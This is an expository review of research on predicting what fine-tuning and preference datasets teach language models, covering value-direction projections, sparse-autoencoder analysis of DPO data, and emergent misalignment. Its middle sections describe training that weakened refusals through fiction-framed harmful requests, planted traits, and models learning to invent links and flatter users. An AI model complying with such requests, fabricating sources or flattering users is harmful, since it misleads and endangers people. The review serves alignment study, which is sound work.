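The test has 43,960 queries, each of which makes a model choose implicitly between two values. Another model judges how far the reply favours each value, using 14 example responses as a guide. A statistical model then combines these judgements into one score per value, much as a chess rating system scores players from their games. In the test on successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning strengthened safety-related values and DPO then weakened them. The later reinforcement learning changed little.

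To predict such changes, the researchers represented each training example in one of three ways:

- **Gradients.** The change in activations that would most reduce the training loss on the example.
- **Activations.** For SFT, the activations on the training reply minus those on the model's own reply. For DPO, the activations on the preferred reply minus those on the rejected one.
- **Text embeddings.** The same subtractions, using a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI instead of the model being trained.

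They gave each value its own direction, taken from the example responses. They then averaged the representations over the dataset, projected the average onto each direction, and compared the ranking of the 265 projections with the ranking of the actual changes.

Most combinations of method and model gave a positive correlation, and activations were the most consistent. They did better than embeddings for DPO but worse for SFT, which fits the earlier evidence that text similarity is sometimes enough. But when training on a dataset of buggy code weakened some safety-related values, the embedding method found only harmless-looking programming requests and missed the effect. The activation method predicted it moderately well.

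Three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, on finance, medicine and sport, also lay in almost the same direction on a map of Llama-8B's two main value dimensions, and the models trained on them ended up with similar value rankings. A good measure of dataset similarity should produce this agreement, but three datasets give only three pairs to compare. All three also consist of advice, so the result doesn't cover the harder comparison with insecure code.

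The evidence is weaker than 265 values suggest, because many of them change together. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the research by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports that the activation method predicted the changes during Olmo's DPO with a rank correlation of 0.741. But most of those changes came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, so a method could get most of the ranking right by detecting only that refusals would fall. Predicting whether refusals will rise or fall is still useful.

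The researchers therefore wrote a second version of the test, with queries and example responses that avoid refusals. The value changes still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, which suggests a more general "safety" factor. They call their prediction results "somewhat inconclusive".

Their DPO experiments show a further problem. The HH-Harmless dataset pairs a safer, preferred reply with a less safe, rejected one, so subtracting the rejected reply from the preferred one points towards safety. Yet training on this dataset made Olmo less safe, because even the preferred replies were much less safe than what Olmo would have written. If the rejected reply is at 0 on a safety direction, the preferred one at 1 and Olmo's own at 3, the usual subtraction gives +1. Subtracting Olmo's own reply from the preferred one gives −2, which in this case correctly predicts that Olmo becomes less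 safe.

The method also does not predict how large the changes will be. It ranks values within one dataset, so it could not have shown that the three misalignment datasets would make Llama overtly misaligned. Training only on the half of a dataset that went against its overall effect produced smaller and less predictable changes. However, 1% of a dataset was usually enough to give nearly the same prediction as all of it, because the average settles quickly, as it did with the Reagan data.

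### Changes that any fine-tuning would cause

Fine-tuning often changes a model in ways that depend little on the dataset, as the New York result suggests. A method can score well by predicting these changes, even if it can't distinguish between two datasets.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the effect of fine-tuning is shared across the traits being trained. They fine-tuned three models to strengthen each of 24 traits, using 50 example replies per trait, and measured how every other trait changed. One predictor of a side effect was the average change caused by training on the other traits. Its rank correlation with the actual side effects was 0.58, even though it ignores which trait the data teach. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the trait definitions and test questions, reached only about 0.35.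 The best predictor, at 0.71, was the change that the same training caused in the other two models.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the shared change mostly moved the model back towards its base version, from before it was trained as an assistant. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. Part of a particular dataset's apparent effect may therefore be the loss of earlier assistant training.

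A similar problem arises when researchers predict which test prompts will get misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) took a reading from the model before fine-tuning and compared it with how far a measure of misalignment moved on each test prompt during fine-tuning. For insecure code, the correlation was about 0.8 from step 20 to the end of training. But the reading for insecure code predicted the movement caused by the teaching-purpose control nearly as well, so it mostly identified prompts on which the measure moves easily.

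In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) explained 20% to 50% of the variance in how well aligned the answers were after fine-tuning. They used only the original model's activations on the test questions, and none of the training data.

For dataset similarity, the relevant test is whether a method ranks *datasets* correctly for a given trait. Suppose one dataset changes three traits by −3, −1 and +2, and another changes them by −2, −1 and +5. A method that always predicts −3, −1 and +2 ranks the traits perfectly for both datasets, but it treats the datasets as identical. *Persona Vectors* compares different datasets along the same direction, so it is a more relevant test than ranking 265 values within one dataset.

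*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also compares datasets directly. It taught a model seven false facts, each with two kinds of training text, and projected the texts onto eight trait directions. Although the directions detected their traits very well, only the sycophancy direction separated the two kinds of text for all seven facts. The results did not show whether this separation reflected the misalignment that resulted from training or just the way the text was written.

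### Reading the text instead

A language model can also predict behaviour changes by reading the dataset, without using activations. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. In the paper's best method, an AI agent inspects the data and rates how coherently and broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the failure usually appears after fine-tuning and how often the model showed it beforehand.

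The method scored 0.801 at separating cases where the failure appeared from cases where it did not (0.5 is chance), on new datasets and stronger models than those it had been fitted to. Leading language models scored only 0.48 to 0.65 when asked directly for a forecast. The combined forecast used the data almost entirely through the rating of breadth, which doesn't depend on the particular failure. This also suggests that a dataset's general tendency to cause misbehaviour is easier to predict than its specific effects.

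Chen and colleagues could not test Data2Behavior on the same questions, because many of the models are proprietary and their activations are unavailable. The two approaches probably fail on different data. A reader can recognise bad advice, but can find almost no sign of a preference for pandas in number lists generated by a model that has one.

### A distance between datasets

Projections turn a dataset into a short list of numbers, one for each trait. With trait directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ from a model $M$, the distance between datasets $A$ and $B$ can be defined as

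$$d_M(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(P_{v_k}(A)-P_{v_k}(B)\big)^2}.$$

In the earlier example, the letters and the code reviews have projection differences of 0.3 and 2.6 for flattery, so they are 2.3 apart on this trait alone. If formality has the direction $(0.8,-0.6)$, their projection differences for formality are 0.4 and 1.8, and the distance across both traits is $\sqrt{2.3^2+1.4^2}\approx 2.7$.

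If both datasets have the same prompts, the model's own replies cancel, leaving only the difference between the two sets of training replies. Any change that fine-tuning would cause regardless of the data also cancels, at least if it is the same for both datasets. This is an advantage over predicting each model's behaviour separately.

The distance depends on the model, as it should, because the same number lists could be far apart for the model that wrote them and close together for another. The distance can also separate datasets that OTDD treats as identical. For a set of DPO pairs, each term becomes the preferred reply minus the rejected one, so swapping the replies flips the sign of every projection. If flattery is the only trait and the original pairs have a projection of 1.5, the swapped pairs have −1.5, and the distance is 3.

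The projections have the same size in both directions, but actual training is less symmetrical. When the Olmo researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs, refusal-related values rose clearly. The original pairs changed these values less, and less predictably. It seems to have been easier to make Olmo safer than to undo its existing safety training.

The choice of traits also affects the distance between datasets. If 100 of the 265 value directions were nearly the same as refusal, two datasets that differed by 1 on refusal would be about 10 apart, while two that differed by 1 on an unrelated value would be 1 apart. Grouping similar values first would reduce this problem. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) sorts 266 values into four groups according to how a larger Olmo model represents them. When a smaller Olmo model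 was trained with DPO, these groups matched the values that changed together better than two existing classifications did.

The distance only reflects the traits chosen for measurement. Two datasets could be at distance zero on flattery and formality even though only one teaches deception. Using the whole activation vector would avoid this, but subject and style might then dominate the distance. A compromise is to use many sparse autoencoder features to predict what a preference dataset, such as Olmo's Dolci, will teach.

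Averaging also hides variety within a dataset. If half of the replies flatter the user and half are equally blunt, their average may be the same as for a dataset of neutral replies. But a model trained on the mixed replies can learn to flatter people about their poetry and be blunt about their code, so the measured distance between the two datasets could be zero even though they produce quite different models.

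## Predicting what a preference dataset will teach with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a model's activations, so researchers don't have to choose traits in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) use these directions to predict which concepts DPO will strengthen or weaken.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

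An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few active features. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$a=\sigma(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d a+b_d.$$

Each entry of $a$ is one feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$. The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions in activation space.

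Suppose activations have two coordinates and the SAE has three features, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. It can rebuild the activation $(3,4)$ from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. The limit on active features favours using the third alone, so a direction that occurs often tends to get its own feature.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) name the concept that a feature matches by showing a language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, and asking how the two groups differ.

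Bhalla and colleagues trained an SAE with about 65,000 features, of which roughly 128 are active at each token. Their main text and appendix differ on which layer and training text they used. On the preference data, the SAE's reconstructions accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, so the method could miss a concept that lies mostly in the other 17%.

A large SAE can also split one concept into several features, such as bold type in Markdown and bold type in LaTeX. Bhalla and colleagues therefore work with clusters of features.

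### From preference pairs to predictions

The main version of the procedure has four steps:

1. Pass both responses in each pair through the model as it is before DPO, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Cluster the features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 clusters.
3. Add up each cluster's activity over both responses, and use the totals to sort the pairs into 512 groups with similar content.
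4. Within each group, measure whether each feature cluster is more common in the preferred responses or the rejected ones.

The third step ignores which response won. If it didn't, the grouping would already contain the pattern that the fourth step looks for.

For pair $i$ and feature $g$, let $c_{ig}$ be the share of the preferred response's tokens on which the feature is active, and $r_{ig}$ the same share for the rejected response. The score for a feature cluster $R$ is

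$$u_{i,R}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g\in R}\Big(\mathbf 1[c_{ig}>0.01]-\mathbf 1[r_{ig}>0.01]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the fraction of the cluster's features present in the preferred response minus the fraction present in the rejected one. A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of tokens. The final statistic for a group of pairs $B$ is

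$$\Delta_{B,R}=\text{average of }u_{i,R}\text{ inside }B-\text{average of }u_{i,R}\text{ outside }B.$$

Suppose a "refusal" cluster has four features. If the preferred response contains one of them and the rejected response contains three, the pair scores $1/4-3/4=-0.5$. If the average score is −0.30 among requests for illegal goods and +0.05 elsewhere, $\Delta$ is −0.35. For these requests, the preferred responses contain fewer refusal features than the rejected ones on average, so DPO should make the model refuse such requests less often.

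Subtracting the outside average removes patterns shared by the whole dataset, such as preferred responses being longer and so containing more features. But it can also remove patterns the model will learn. If the preference for bold type is equally strong in every group, $\Delta$ is zero in all of them, even though DPO will probably make the model use more bold type.

A second version clusters the features that are active in prompts. For a given cluster, it selects the pairs whose prompts express that cluster most strongly and compares the preferences in those pairs with the preferences in the rest. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

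### The test on Dolci

Dolci is the training data that the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models, and its preference dataset has 259,922 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data, made their predictions, and then ran DPO on the preference pairs. They sampled the model's responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each feature cluster had changed.

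Predicted and observed changes matched with an $R^2$ of 0.9 for the main version and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. The lower figure is unsurprising because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, but the test is easier than it sounds. DPO makes the preferred responses more likely on these same prompts, so successful training should move the model's responses towards the features of the preferred ones. The result is still informative because this doesn't always happen. In the Olmo values study, training on safer replies made Olmo less safe. However, the result doesn't show how the model will behave in new situations.

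The prediction and the outcome also use the same features, so they share any errors in them. If a cluster labelled "refusal" actually responds to short replies, the prediction can match the outcome perfectly even though the label is wrong.

The $R^2$ is computed across concepts within one dataset, so it may partly reflect changes that DPO on almost any preference data would cause. Predicting Dolci's effects from the changes caused by a different preference dataset would be a useful baseline.

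### Compliance with harmful requests

The safety results test generalisation better, because they come from standard benchmarks instead of Dolci prompts and don't rely on SAE features. The method had found groups of pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of these requests used fiction as an excuse. In one, the user tells the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer.

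DPO weakened the model's safeguards, as predicted. The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses across the benchmarks. The first three models were trained on Dolci's preference data, and the last on the similar Tulu 3 collection.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
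| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

The small rise for Olmo 3 7B could be retraining noise, but the other three are larger.

The filter drops the pairs in which the rejected response looks most like a refusal compared with the preferred one. Reward shaping keeps every pair but changes the DPO loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda(s^+-s^-)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $m$ is the usual DPO margin (how far training has already shifted the model towards the preferred response), and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are refusal scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The pressure to increase the margin is $\sigma$ applied to the negative of the bracketed total. Without the offset, it is 0.5 at $m=0$. With $\lambda=-2$, if the rejected response's refusal score is one point higher, the offset is +2 and the pressure falls to 0.12. If the preferred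 response's score is one point higher, the offset is −2 and the pressure rises to 0.88. Because reward shaping also gives extra weight to pairs that favour refusal, it can make a model safer than it was before DPO.

Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, but their results give good reason to prefer the filter. With the filter, all four models complied with harmless requests more often than before DPO, between 93% and 98% of the time. With reward shaping, three of the four complied less often than before, and Olmo 3 7B's rate fell from 90% to 80%. Both methods kept most of the accuracy that DPO had gained.

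The SAE helped to find the problem, but both fixes relied instead on a single refusal direction, calculated from harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way as the trait directions in the previous section. The results therefore don't show whether SAE clusters would pick out the right examples to remove.

### Invented links and flattery about physics

The version that starts from prompts found narrower problems. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the preferred responses contained many links, and the trained model answered such requests with links that were almost always invented. When users asked confused or speculative physics questions, the preferred responses often praised them for thinking deeply. Another group rewarded comic fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills nearby fish, and a fourth taught the model to recognise AI benchmarks.

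Bhalla and colleagues tested each behaviour on 100 prompts. Lower is better in every row, and a dash means they did not report that kind of fix.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best filter | Best reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise for physics questions (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |
| Typical elements of the fan fiction (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | – |
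| Correctly naming a benchmark | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

DPO strengthened all four behaviours, as predicted. The physics result is especially useful because general sycophancy tests showed little change, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed it. But these were some of the most striking predictions in the dataset, so their success doesn't show how often such predictions come true.

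The fixes worked poorly. The link filter removed 9,732 pairs whose preferred responses contained links, but prevented only about 15% of the increase in links. Reward shaping prevented about 44% of the increase in praise for physics questions. Of the four improvements, only the one for links was statistically significant.

Removing the fan-fiction group left the score at 3.91, slightly higher than with all the data. This weakens the claim in Goodfire's announcement of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, that the method can trace each behaviour to the data responsible, because removing the examples that cause a behaviour should reduce it. Bhalla and colleagues found many more such stories in Olmo's SFT data, so the model may have already learned the behaviour, and other DPO examples may then have strengthened it. A strong preference within a group is a good clue about what the model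 will learn, but it doesn't show that the model learns it from that group.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing models. The announcement does acknowledge that the fixes for links and physics flattery only partly worked.

### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the data, so they knew the correct answer in advance. One trait was a habit of mentioning goblins. They replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which the preferred response had the trait and the rejected response was neutral. They also rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses, because DPO does not easily strengthen a behaviour the model almost never shows. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions.

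They then repeated DPO with one of four fixes: reward shaping, inoculation prompting, adding the trait's direction to the activations during training, or leaving individual tokens out of the loss. All four greatly reduced the goblins. Leaving out tokens worked less well for planted traits such as overconfidence, which are spread across a whole response rather than limited to a few words.

The experiment is a much better test of removing the goblins than of discovering them. The researchers built the goblin direction from responses they generated with and without goblins, so they already knew what to look for. Goodfire writes that the pipeline also identified the goblins, but the paper describes only their removal.

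Even a successful search would prove little, because comparing word counts in the preferred and rejected responses would also reveal the goblins. In a harder test, the planted trait would have no obvious vocabulary, and the people running the search would not know what it was.

### An interpretable distance

The same scores could provide a distance between two preference datasets. Let $\bar u_m(A)$ be the average score of feature cluster $m$ over all the pairs in dataset $A$. Then

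$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_m\big(\bar u_m(A)-\bar u_m(B)\big)^2}.$$

This distance uses the plain averages because $\Delta$ removes whatever is common to the whole dataset. For example, suppose $A$ scores −0.20 on refusal and +0.10 on links, while $B$ scores +0.10 and +0.06. The distance is about 0.30, and refusal accounts for 98% of the squared distance. A developer would learn that the datasets differ mainly in how they treat refusals.

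Like the distance based on trait directions, this distance detects swapped preferences. It would need a baseline, because even two random halves of one dataset would have a nonzero distance between them.

It would also share the weakness that the HH-Harmless dataset revealed, because the scores ignore what the model would have written itself.

The concepts aren't fully separate either. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one kind of formatting, such as bold type, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emoji. SAE features had smaller side effects but also removed less of the intended formatting. A difference on one concept may therefore change several behaviours.

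Nobody appears to have tested whether such a distance predicts the behaviour distance between trained models. Existing work mostly uses SAEs to describe how datasets differ. Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in each dataset that contain a given feature, then subtract one share from the other. *LatentDiff* (2026) uses SAE features to find the images that best distinguish two collections.

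*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares seven preference datasets. In LMArena, which collects votes from chatbot users, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after controlling for length. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. This difference affects what models learn, since relabelling the harmful LMArena examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. But Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each dataset, so the datasets have no common list of features on which to subtract one from another. Matching features between SAEs is difficult because one SAE may split a concept that another merges into a more specific feature (*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, 2026).

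In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this kind of prediction. They add a few training examples to a model's prompt and record which 100 SAE features change most. For a set of maths problems, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. They then measure how strongly examples from another subject affect the same features, and use this to predict how much fine-tuning will change the model's accuracy in that subject.

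With their more reliable measure, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.7 for training data on maths, coding and health. This tests the method on new subjects, which the Dolci experiment did not do. However, the main maths results cover only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and selecting extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The method predicts the size of a change but not its direction. Direction hardly mattered for the maths training, after which accuracy fell in nearly every subject, but it would matter a great deal when comparing a dataset that strengthens refusals with one that weakens them.
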